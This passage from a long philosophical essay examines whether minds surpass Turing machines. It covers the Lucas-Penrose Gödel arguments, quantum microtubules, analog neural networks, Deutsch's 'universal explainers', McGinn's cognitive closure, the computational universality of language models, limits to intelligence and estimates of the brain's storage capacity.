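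Lucas (1968) replied in *Satan stultified* that his argument was always a "schema of disproof" for any particular version of mechanism, not a direct proof, and that it starts only when the mechanist makes a specific claim. He also agreed that the argument can't be purely mathematical. But his reply leaves out mechanists who make no specific claim. They can believe that some machine matches the mind without knowing which one, much as we can believe that someone committed a murder before there is a suspect.

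### Penrose's version

Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, gave his own versions in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He uses a form of the theorem that goes back to Turing and concerns computations that never stop.

Suppose that *A* is a procedure for recognising such computations, and that whenever *A* halts on the pair (*q*, *n*), computation number *q* runs forever on the input *n*. Running *A* on the pair (*n*, *n*) is a computation with the single input *n*, so it has some number *k* in the list. Running *A* on (*k*, *k*) is then the same as running computation *k* on the input *k*. If that run halted, it would follow that computation *k* runs forever on *k*, which is a contradiction. So the run never halts. We can establish this by the reasoning above, but *A* can't, because it would have to halt on (*k*, *k*) to do so.

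From this Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning one that never certifies a falsehood. Few of his critics dispute this, and the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, calls it "certainly correct". But a mathematician might still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody can tell is sound.

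In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) restated a further argument from the 1994 book, which he complained that almost all of them had missed. A mathematician reasons about a system *F* as follows:

1. Suppose that *F* contains all the methods of proof that humans could in principle use. Call this supposition "I am *F*".
2. Those methods are sound, so *F* is sound.
3. Let *F*′ be *F* with "I am *F*" added as an axiom. On the same supposition, *F*′ is sound as well.
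4. Then *G*(*F*′) is true, and *F*′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just derived *G*(*F*′) from the supposition that I am *F*, and *F*′ is supposed to capture everything I can derive in that way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*.

An advantage of this version is that the mathematician only has to suppose which system she is, not find out. The philosopher David Chalmers objected to step 2. He argued that being certain of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a computer, so the contradiction in step 6 doesn't show that computation is the cause.

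Penrose answers with the example of a reasoner that outputs only statements that particular computations never halt, and asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This reasoner can privately trust its own judgements without contradiction. Penrose is right about the example, but no computer could be that reasoner, since Turing proved that no computer can identify every computation that never halts. If a reasoner is a computer and can follow Gödel's argument, complete certainty of its own soundness does lead to contradiction. So either mathematicians are not computers or they lack that kind of certainty, and the example gives no reason to prefer the first possibility.

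Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, preferred the second. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message that Ravi Narayan Sarma (2006) sent to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes a passage in which McCullough agreed that we can't formalise our own reasoning and be absolutely certain that the result is sound. McCullough took this to be a limit on how well we can reason about our own reasoning, not an advantage of humans over computers.

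### Errors and programs too complicated to understand

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but says that these can be corrected and that he is concerned with what humans could perceive in principle. If mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, he warns, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding would come crashing to the ground".

That seems too strong. Feferman reports that all the mathematics used in science can apparently be formalised in a system that is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. A contradiction among the more exotic principles of set theory would make mathematicians' methods as a whole unsound, but the mathematics used to build bridges would still work.

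Putnam is more troubled that Penrose describes an ideal mathematician, who never runs out of time or patience, when only actual mathematicians have brains. Even if no program captures the standards of ideal mathematics, it wouldn't follow that no program captures a brain that tries, often unsuccessfully, to live up to them. Penrose grants that this position may seem reasonable, but asks how purely computational beings could strive towards a non-computational ideal. One answer is that they can approximate it, as a computer can print more and more digits of a number without ever finishing.

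Putnam's main objection is that Penrose overlooked programs that are short enough to write down but too long to understand. Penrose had considered a program simple enough to grasp fully, and argued that it would be odd if we couldn't see why it worked. He had also considered a program too long for anyone to write down. Putnam's example falls between the two: a program that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We could print it and run it, but nobody could understand it well enough to know that it produced only correct mathematics. If the brain runs a program of this kind, mathematicians can be computers without violating Gödel's theorem.

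Penrose replies by asking where such a program could have come from. He argues that natural selection is unlikely to have produced it, because skill at advanced set theory was of no use to our remote ancestors, and he suggests that selection instead favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But someone who thinks that understanding is computational can also say that selection favoured a general capacity, which later turned out to be good for mathematics. If people developed the program by training, Penrose says, they would know the training procedure even if its product was too complicated to follow, and they could construct the product's formal system from the procedure. They could do this, though, without knowing that the system is sound.

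Maudlin imagines a computer that uses quantum mechanics to simulate every particle in Penrose's brain. A second program translates questions about Turing machines into signals to the simulated auditory nerve, and detects when the simulated voice announces that it is unassailably convinced that a given machine will never halt. Together, the two programs are an algorithm for judging Turing machines. Penrose couldn't read this algorithm in his lifetime, let alone prove that its verdicts are consistent. He might trust it if he were told that it accurately copied him, but that would be empirical evidence, and the Gödel argument requires mathematical knowledge.

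Someone can reject mechanism without accepting these arguments. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible because mathematicians don't discover proofs by mechanically searching through all of them. But he says that Penrose's Gödelian argument does nothing to support this view. He also lists technical errors in Penrose's book, but says that correcting them would not change Penrose's main case.

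Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number equations, which no human proof could ever settle. Penrose recalls that as a student he was disturbed that some mathematical truths might be inaccessible to human reason, and was "enormously gratified" to learn that Gödel's theorem did not state this, though the theorem doesn't rule it out either. George Boolos, a logician whom Feferman quotes, thought that even Gödel's either/or conclusion was too hasty, because it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

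### Quantum processes in the brain

If Maudlin's simulation is possible, the brain's physics is computable and Penrose is wrong. Penrose accepts this consequence, so he thinks the brain must depend on undiscovered physics.

Known quantum physics would not be enough to let the brain compute what no computer can. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a blend, or superposition, of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer can store these numbers to any desired precision, update them step by step and work out the probability of each result. For 300 qubits it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than any real machine could store. But whether a problem is computable doesn't depend on how much time or memory it takes, so quantum computers can solve some problems faster but can't solve any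 that are beyond a Turing machine.

Penrose looks for something uncomputable in the way superpositions end. In standard quantum theory, a superposition develops smoothly until someone makes a measurement, and then one of the possible outcomes occurs at random. He finds these two rules incompatible and wants a single theory to replace them. According to Einstein, mass bends space-time, so an object in a superposition of two positions would put space-time itself into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose proposes that this superposition is unstable and collapses to one shape after a calculable time, without any observer. He calls this process objective reduction.

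Penrose developed the biological side with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist. Microtubules, hollow tubes in a cell's internal skeleton, are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of different shapes together. In their account, when enough mass is involved, objective reduction selects one pattern of shapes, and this changes the strengths of synapses over a wide area, probably involving at least thousands of neurons. The selection of the pattern would be the uncomputable step.

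Nothing in the proposal yet shows that the selection is uncomputable. Penrose says his reasons for expecting this are "far from conclusive", and the most similar theory by other physicists makes the outcome purely random. His Gödelian argument also requires the missing theory to provide more than uncomputability. The argument applies equally to an imaginary machine that can look up whether any Turing machine halts, to a machine that can do the same for machines of the first kind, and so on. Penrose accepts that the mind must exceed all of them. One could also take this as a sign that the argument is flawed, since it seems to rule out almost any mechanism that somebody could specify exactly.

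A more practical problem is that the brain is warm and wet, and each collision with a water molecule or an ion can disturb a superposition. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition could last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules, and even less time in neurons that are in a superposition of firing and not firing. Neurons take around a thousandth of a second or longer to do anything, and a thousandth of a second is about ten billion times the microtubule figure.

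Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the superposed states were much further apart than in theirs. With their own values they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, much longer than Tegmark's but still well short of the tens of milliseconds that Hameroff and Penrose wanted. The three suggested that ordered water and layers of charged particles might shield the microtubules and close the gap. Penrose had conceded in 1996 that it was a "fundamental problem" to explain how a quantum state could be maintained in microtubules and spread across synapses to other neurons.

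Two experiments published in 2024 have encouraged supporters. Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that networks of tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, can emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect, at room temperature. Researchers at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The first result concerns light, not superpositions of protein shapes. The second suggests that anaesthetics may act partly on microtubules, but they could do so through ordinary chemistry. Neither experiment tested for objective reduction, and even a long-lived quantum state in a living neuron would not be evidence of anything uncomputable.

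### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that certain neural networks could compute more than a Turing machine. These networks require no new physics beyond quantities that vary continuously. Each network has a fixed number of units. At each step, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the total, limited to between 0 and 1.

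The power of such a network depends on what kind of numbers its weights are. With whole numbers, it is a finite-state machine. With fractions, it can do exactly what a Turing machine can, because a single unit can store a whole tape in the digits of its output and move along the tape by multiplying or dividing. With arbitrary real numbers, it can do more. If all the Turing machines are numbered, one possible weight has 1 as its *n*th binary digit if machine *n* halts when started on a blank tape, and 0 if it doesn't. This weight is a well-defined number between 0 and 1. A network with this weight can shift the digits along one at a time until it reaches the *n*th, and so determine whether machine *n* halts, which no Turing machine can do for every *n*.

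The proof is correct, but the network is a lookup table with infinitely many entries, because all the answers are already stored in the weight. As Lokhorst explains, Siegelmann showed that these networks are equivalent to Turing machines that receive "advice", an extra string of symbols for each length of input. The advice makes the machine more powerful only if no finite rule could generate it.

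Something would then have to put the right digits into the brain. Lokhorst argues that the human genome can't do so because it contains only a finite amount of information, so if the brain has this ability, it must come from physics or chemistry and wouldn't be exclusively human. He considers the reply that the brain might be the only device that uses nature's uncomputable processes, and compares it to Descartes's claim that the brain is the only organ in contact with an immaterial soul. Nobody explains in either case why the brain should be the only one. Chance could also set the digits. They would then almost certainly follow no computable rule, but they wouldn't be the answers to any question.

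The network must also read its weights precisely. Recovering a weight's thousandth binary digit requires a precision of about one part in 10³⁰¹, whereas a signal in a real cell may have only around a hundred distinguishable levels. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any amount of analog noise, however small, reduces such networks to the power of finite-state machines. The 1999 theorem of Maass and Sontag sets a stricter limit because it covers noise with no maximum size, such as noise that follows a bell curve. A very large disturbance is unlikely but always possible, so the network loses track of its distant past, as the unreliable push-button lamp does.

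Lokhorst collected every objection he could think of to the idea that humans exceed Turing machines, and he found some more convincing than others. He defends the objections based on noise and on the finite number of states a brain can have. He doesn't rely on the possibility that space and time are discrete, which many physicists believe but nobody has established. He also mentions strict finitism, a philosophy of mathematics that rejects all infinite objects, including the Turing machine's endless tape, but he doesn't say whether he accepts it.

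He does find one argument suspect. A follower of Lucas might claim that gifted mathematicians exceed even Siegelmann's networks because they can reliably decide whether two real numbers are exactly equal, which she proved her networks can't do. But there is no reason to think that mathematicians can do it either. Someone who compares two endless decimals digit by digit and finds that the first million digits agree still doesn't know whether the next ones will.

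### What could count as evidence

It is hard to see how anyone could observe hypercomputation. Maudlin applies the lookup-table argument to Penrose and concludes that no sequence of keystrokes could prove that its author was not a computer, because a computer with stored replies could match Penrose in any conversation he could follow.

Penrose calls this "a very odd line of reasoning". Astronomers have also made only finitely many observations of the solar system, and a stored list could reproduce those too, but nobody concludes that we can learn nothing about gravity from them. He adds that the understanding behind any stored answers to mathematical questions would belong to the programmer, much as Block had argued about his conversation machine.

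His comparison with astronomy is a good one, but astronomers prefer Newton's laws to a list of positions because the laws are simple and predict new observations. Lokhorst considers the same comparison and points out that nobody has yet offered theoretical reasons of this kind for regarding the brain as more than a finite-state machine.

Penrose explains how evidence for hypercomputation could be indirect. No single experiment could show that the world is deterministic, but physicists used to believe that it was, because Newton's theory had passed many other tests and can be mathematically proved to be deterministic. For hypercomputation, physicists would likewise need a well-tested theory with provably uncomputable consequences. Neuroscientists would also need to find the relevant process in neurons and show that it affects what people do. Penrose acknowledges that his theory "has yet to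 be discovered".

Behaviour could still provide weaker evidence. No program can correctly decide, for every program up to a length much greater than its own, whether that program halts. A person who could do this for programs longer than any description of her brain would be doing something that no computer of her brain's size could do, although a larger one might. Humans show no sign of this ability. For example, a few lines of code can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. In 1742 Christian Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists, and mathematicians still don't know whether the program would ever halt.

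## Arguments that human thought has no fixed limit

Even if a Turing machine can compute everything a person can, human thought might still have no fixed limit. A program only a few lines long can generate new numbers forever by repeatedly adding 1. Human thought might likewise follow a finite set of rules that can produce new sentences and explanations without end.

### Endlessly many sentences

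Nearly every adult can produce and understand a potentially infinite number of sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, this observation motivated Chomsky's work in linguistics. A finite grammar can generate so many sentences because some of its rules apply to their own results. In English, a clause can describe a noun, and that clause can contain another noun with a clause of its own:

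- One level: The letter the tenant wrote vanished.
- Two levels: The letter the tenant the landlord evicted wrote vanished.
- Three levels: The letter the tenant the landlord the council fined evicted wrote vanished.

The sentence "The letter the tenant the landlord the council fined evicted wrote vanished" is grammatical. It means that the council fined the landlord, who evicted the tenant, who wrote the letter, which vanished. To understand it, a listener has to remember four nouns and then match them with four verbs in reverse order. The rule for putting one clause inside another allows any number of levels, so English has no longest sentence.

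Few people can follow even three levels at normal speed. Chomsky (1965) accounted for this by separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it, which is also affected by memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention and mistakes. His theory describes an ideal speaker-listener free of these problems. On this view, the rules set no limit, and people fail on long sentences only because they run out of memory.

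In writing, linguists have found at most three levels of clauses nested in the middle of a sentence, as in the examples above, and in speech even two are practically absent. Nesting at the end of a sentence is easier because a reader can finish each clause before the next begins, as in "The council fined the landlord who evicted the tenant who wrote the letter that vanished," which also has three levels. Even so, *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, a study of English, Finnish, German and Swedish, reports that writers avoid going deeper than three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones. Each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, so clauses at level four are about 343 times rarer than those at level one. A larger collection of texts in 17 languages showed no depth at which nesting stops altogether.

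These findings fit the view that people have an unlimited rule and a limited memory, but they also fit a speaker who is a finite-state machine with separate states for one, two and three levels. Researchers usually prefer the unlimited rule because it is simpler to state. *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* makes this idea precise and finds that whether a finite language counts as "essentially infinite" depends on the kind of grammar a researcher chooses. The infinity of language is therefore partly a result of how researchers describe it.

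Some evidence suggests that the rule is more than a convenient description. With a pencil, a reader can work out the three-level sentence, or one with six levels, by underlining each noun and joining it to its verb. The pencil would not help someone who had learned only a fixed list of patterns.

The ability to produce endlessly many sentences doesn't distinguish people from machines, since a short program can print nested sentences for as long as it has memory. It also doesn't show that people can think every possible thought, because an infinite set can still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out 7. Chomsky believes that human minds can solve some questions, which he calls problems, but will never solve others, which he calls mysteries.

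### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the idea of such mysteries. He calls people "universal explainers", by which he means that they can understand anything that can be explained. His target is a speculation by the astrophysicist Martin Rees that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The core of the argument appears in Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, and runs roughly as follows:

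1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain has such a set.
4. So a human brain can carry out any thinking that any other mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can make up for differences in speed and memory.
6. So people can understand whatever an alien or an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human thought) can understand.

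Lucas and Penrose deny premise 1. Deutsch bases it on physics in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, where he argues that a computer can in principle emulate, in any desired detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. Premise 2 is a standard result about computers.

Premise 3 is true of a person with enough paper. Turing modelled his machine on someone calculating by hand, and anyone who can follow simple written rules can do what the machine does. The premise isn't strictly true of a brain alone, because universality requires unlimited memory and a brain's memory is finite.

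A person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation. For example, a person could work through by hand the 10¹⁰ operations that ResNet-152 uses to label a picture and arrive at the same label. At ten seconds per operation, with no sleep, this would take about 3,200 years.

Deutsch accepts limits of this sort. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he says that two people can have only so many conversations before they die, and that some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He claims that the hardware of different minds differs only in speed and memory.

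The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 6. The person with the pencil can get the label "tabby cat" without knowing that the numbers came from a photograph, let alone one of a cat. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but doesn't understand a word. Some people reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Even if they do, the man still doesn't, and Deutsch's conclusion is about what people can understand.

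Deutsch treats explanation as a separate matter of software and gives another argument for this view. If some concept, or the ability to fall in love, depended on a special part of the brain, that part would affect the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so a person born without the part could gain the ability by having the device fitted.

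If brains are computable, this is probably right, but it shows only that people could be changed into beings who understand the concept. In the same interview, Deutsch says that even an ape could be programmed with a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons. That doesn't mean apes as they are can understand quantum theory. If "can understand" includes what someone could understand after such changes, then the claim that people can understand everything could be true even if people with ordinary brains cannot.

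Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that ordinary people differ widely. In a US literacy survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of adults scored at the lowest level and couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a difficulty shared by so many people can't be a hardware defect and must come from their existing ideas and interests. He compared these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

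Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain if differences in ability come from choices and culture. Deutsch replied that correlations are common and that adults might treat the twins alike because of some unidentified feature they share. He could be right, but if every failure to understand something counts as a missing idea or a lack of interest, it is hard to see what observation would count against the claim that people are universal explainers.

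### How paper and other people extend a brain

Premise 5 has better support, since people have made up for poor memories for thousands of years. Deutsch gives writing and tallying as early examples. Multiplying 4,738 by 6,295 in one's head is hard because it takes sixteen single-digit products, and most people forget the early ones before they reach the last. On paper, each step needs only two digits and perhaps a carried digit. The brain supplies a small, fixed set of rules, and the paper stores everything else, as a Turing machine's tape does.

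However, a person still has to read what is on the paper. Zheng and Meister's highest figure for reading English is 45 bits per second, and at that rate someone who read without a break for 80 years would take in about 14 gigabytes. A good index helps a reader find the right page, but it doesn't help her hold a thousand pages in mind at once, which some ideas might require.

Other people provide more memory and can work in parallel. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills thousands of pages in several hundred papers. Probably no one has checked all of it. A community can therefore establish a result that none of its members could have established alone, and that perhaps none of them fully understands.

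Computers have made this kind of help much faster, and Deutsch expects people to benefit from the same hardware that AGIs will run on. That may keep humanity from falling behind machines, if people can connect the hardware to their own thinking. But the claim is then about a person and a computer together, and a person who solves a problem with an AI system has not shown that a brain could solve it alone.

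### Truths that human minds may never reach

Deutsch has also argued that if there were an explanation we could never reach even with more speed and memory, the world would not be explicable, and that believing this is like believing in the supernatural. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn describes how a fact could have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp but ours can't, a possibility Deutsch's argument leaves out.

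McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so events that atoms explain would always puzzle it. It might still notice that these events needed an explanation, as a child can appreciate a problem without understanding the solution.

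McGinn believes that humans are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain, which he calls *P*, explains how the brain produces experience. He argues that we can't discover *P* through introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He argues that we can't discover it by studying the brain either, because we perceive only things arranged in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain why there is any experience at all.

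Scientists often infer things they can't perceive, so McGinn also needs to show that we couldn't infer *P*. He argues that we form concepts of hidden things by extending what we observe, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. To explain physical observations of the brain, we introduce only what those observations require. They don't require consciousness, so he concludes that this process wouldn't lead us to *P*.

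On McGinn's view, even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still fail if they formed their concepts in the same two ways we do. He leaves open whether a very different mind could succeed, perhaps one that thought about brains and experiences as abstractly as we think about numbers. He and Deutsch disagree here, because Deutsch holds that hardware can differ only in speed and memory.

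Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory of something with feeling that the theory makes sense. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to predict how particles behave, even if nobody intuitively grasps how a particle can be in two places at once. In the same way, scientists might find the correct theory of consciousness and still be baffled by it. People have also felt that they understood false theories, such as the theory that the sun goes round the earth.

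This is a good answer to the part of McGinn's case that relies on bafflement. He asks readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove the mystery, and their failure to do so doesn't show that a theory that removes it can't be written down. But his claim about how people form concepts is more than a report of bafflement, so it needs a different reply. Researchers can ask people what they are experiencing as well as observe their brains, and look for a theory that explains both. McGinn himself allows that we can recognise a connection between things known through different faculties, so it is unclear why he expects us to find *P* through only one of them at a time.

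Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they haven't shown human minds can reach every truth. McGinn's general point, that there was no evolutionary pressure for us to be able to answer every question, is plausible even if his example fails. Nobody has identified a specific truth that people definitely can't reach, and doing so would be hard, because anyone who could describe it in enough detail would already be close to reaching it.

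If human minds cannot grasp some truths, they are easier to match, because a machine can equal people's task performance without explaining anything that people can't. The machine might share our blind spots, especially if it learned from human writing, or it might have others of its own.

### Language models with unlimited memory

Universality would set people apart from machines only if machines lacked it. Every ordinary computer is universal, except that its memory is finite. Researchers have also proved universality for language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

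A language model that always gives the same output for the same text, and can read only a limited amount of text at a time, is a finite-state machine. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, overcame this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to the model's parameters, the combined system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine.

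Ordinary software interpreted the model's outputs and controlled the memory, so a sceptic could say that the model had too much help. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed that software. Its method uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer from the 1960s that works on a row of symbols. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the row and deletes the first symbol.

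If every rule moves the first symbol to the end, the row ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. Every stored symbol eventually returns to the front, so the system can reach all of its memory while reading only a small part of it at a time. Some rules delete one symbol and add two, so the row can grow. Without these rules, the memory could never be longer than the original input, and the system would be less powerful than a Turing machine.

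Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols can simulate a particular universal Turing machine. They then wrote one set of instructions for the model gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked that it applied every rule correctly. The model could therefore carry out any computation, as long as the row of symbols can grow without limit and the model always chooses its most likely output.

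Both conditions are idealisations. Real computers run out of memory, and people usually run these models with some randomness. If the model got one step in a million wrong, a computation of a billion steps would almost certainly fail. The procedure also differs from normal text generation. When the row is too long for the model to read at once, each new symbol goes at the far end of the row instead of right after the text the model has just read.

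Even under these conditions, the result shows very little about ability. The universal machine in the proof has 15 internal states and two symbols, so it has at most 30 rules. A clerk could follow them without knowing what she was computing. The model has to look up 2,027 rules reliably, which a small table in an ordinary program would do better. If someone used the system to play chess, all the skill would come from the chess program they wrote into its memory.

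The same is true of people, which is a problem for Deutsch's argument. With enough memory, gemini-1.5-pro-001 meets the hardware requirement in premise 3 as well as a person does. If universal hardware were enough, the model would be a universal explainer, but Deutsch doesn't think any existing program is one. The difference must therefore be in the software, which is the weakest part of his argument.

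In his 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that the software lacks the ability to choose its own aims. A chess program searches for a win because its designers have excluded every other aim. An AGI could decide to play for an interesting position, invent a different game or refuse to play. He concludes that an AGI would have no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output, so engineers couldn't produce an AGI by training a program to meet a set objective.

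This may be a reason to doubt that training will find such a program, but it isn't a reason to doubt that the program would have an input-output function. A person who refuses to play chess is still responding to her situation, so the finiteness argument covers refusals as well as moves. Deutsch agrees that a machine could be as open-ended as a person and thinks universality guarantees this.

### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

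Arle's asymptotic intelligence thesis contradicts any claim that thought is unlimited, whether in people or machines. It holds that intelligence approaches a ceiling set by physics and diminishing returns, which are separate reasons and support different conclusions.

Physics implies that AI progress must stop somewhere. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that improvements in software, chip technology and chip production will each eventually level off, and that progress could slow much earlier. But such a limit could be as far above human ability as the Bekenstein bound is.

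Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. Suppose a system's ability goes up by one point each time its computing power increases tenfold. Each point takes ten times as much additional computing power as the last, yet the total can pass any number. Ability approaches a ceiling only if the gains shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 1. Evidence that further progress takes more and more resources is not enough by itself to distinguish these cases.

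In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says diminishing returns are very likely if brains keep adding cells. This is a good reason to think evolution couldn't have made people arbitrarily clever by giving them bigger brains. It applies less clearly to computers, which don't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts.

Test scores that flatten out are weaker evidence of a limit. A commenter on the forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that scores on a fixed test must level off as they approach the maximum, however fast the systems are improving. Researchers also tend not to publish tests that the best systems already pass.

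The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that the benefits of intelligence level off when physical resources stay fixed. A cleverer controller can improve a production line, but the factory still needs robots, and new medicines still need trials on people. This seems right for many kinds of work, but a limit on what a mind can get done doesn't imply a limit on how well it can think.

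The thesis therefore has good support for the claim that intelligence has some limit, but little for any claim about how high that limit is. It also gives no reason to think that machines will fail to reach human-level intelligence. People already have that level of intelligence, so any limit that physics imposes must be at least that high.

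## How much information the brain stores, compared with AI models

Researchers can estimate how much information the brain stores in two ways. They can count its synapses and multiply by the number of bits each one can hold, or they can test how much people remember. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000. Both are still better guides to how much memory a machine would need to match human intelligence than the Bekenstein bound, which is the same for a living brain and a dead one.

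### Counting synapses

Most neuroscientists believe that the brain stores long-term memories mainly by changing the strengths of its synapses. In *Hostages*, the mathematician Mordecki (2026) writes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses connecting about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons. The synapse range is tenfold because nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. Even published neuron counts vary widely, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, because brains, brain regions and counting methods differ.

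A synapse that can only be strong or weak stores one bit, and a synapse with 16 distinguishable strengths stores four. The number of distinguishable strengths depends on how precisely the brain sets them. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes and shared the same activity in the receiving cell. If experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets strength.

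The researchers reconstructed a block of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, using electron microscope images of thin slices. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. Most were on small bulbs called spine heads, whose volume is closely related to the strength of the synapse. With tissue from two more rats, the team had 17 suitable pairs. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with the standard deviation of their volumes typically 8.3 per cent of the mean, for small and large heads alike. Randomly chosen pairs would match this well only about once in 5,000 tries.

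The largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To work out how many distinct sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues represented each size by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.3 per cent of its mean. They spaced the curves so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. This makes each size about 17 per cent larger than the last, and the number of sizes is

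*N* = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

With 26 possible sizes, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits, since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7. Using a standard of 76 per cent instead of 69 per cent makes little difference, as it gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the main block of tissue with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and grouped them into bins, starting a new bin whenever the next head differed too much from the smallest in the current one. This produced 24 bins. If the heads were spread evenly among the bins, each synapse would store log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. The actual spread was slightly uneven, which reduces the figure to 4.1 bits.

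The newer method is more reliable because it doesn't assume that sizes fill the whole range without gaps. When Samavat and colleagues added one unusually large spine head from another data set, the older method's count rose to 39 sizes, while theirs rose only from 24 to 25. The two studies used the same tissue, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both figures come from one part of the rat hippocampus, and the number of distinguishable strengths varies between brain regions.

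At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 59 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ synapses hold 590 terabytes. Other published figures are often near the top of this range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) adopts about 1,000 terabytes, although it misreports Bartol's 4.7 bits as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) cites earlier estimates of 500 to 1,000 terabytes but proposes 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, about 7,500 to 15,000 times as much. This figure is much more speculative than the estimates based on synapses. It assumes that the brain stores memories as repeating patterns of electrical activity, an idea the paper develops from simulations of small spheres of neurons.

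### Testing what people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, took the other approach in 1986. Merkle (1988) writes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out at the other end.

He analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, because even a vague memory can help someone choose the right answer. Often a second group took the test without having seen or heard the material, which showed how many answers people could guess correctly.

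If people who studied some material answer 90 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly, and people who didn't study it get 50 per cent, the simplest conversion from scores to bits gives about half a bit of memory per question. Landauer divided the total amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

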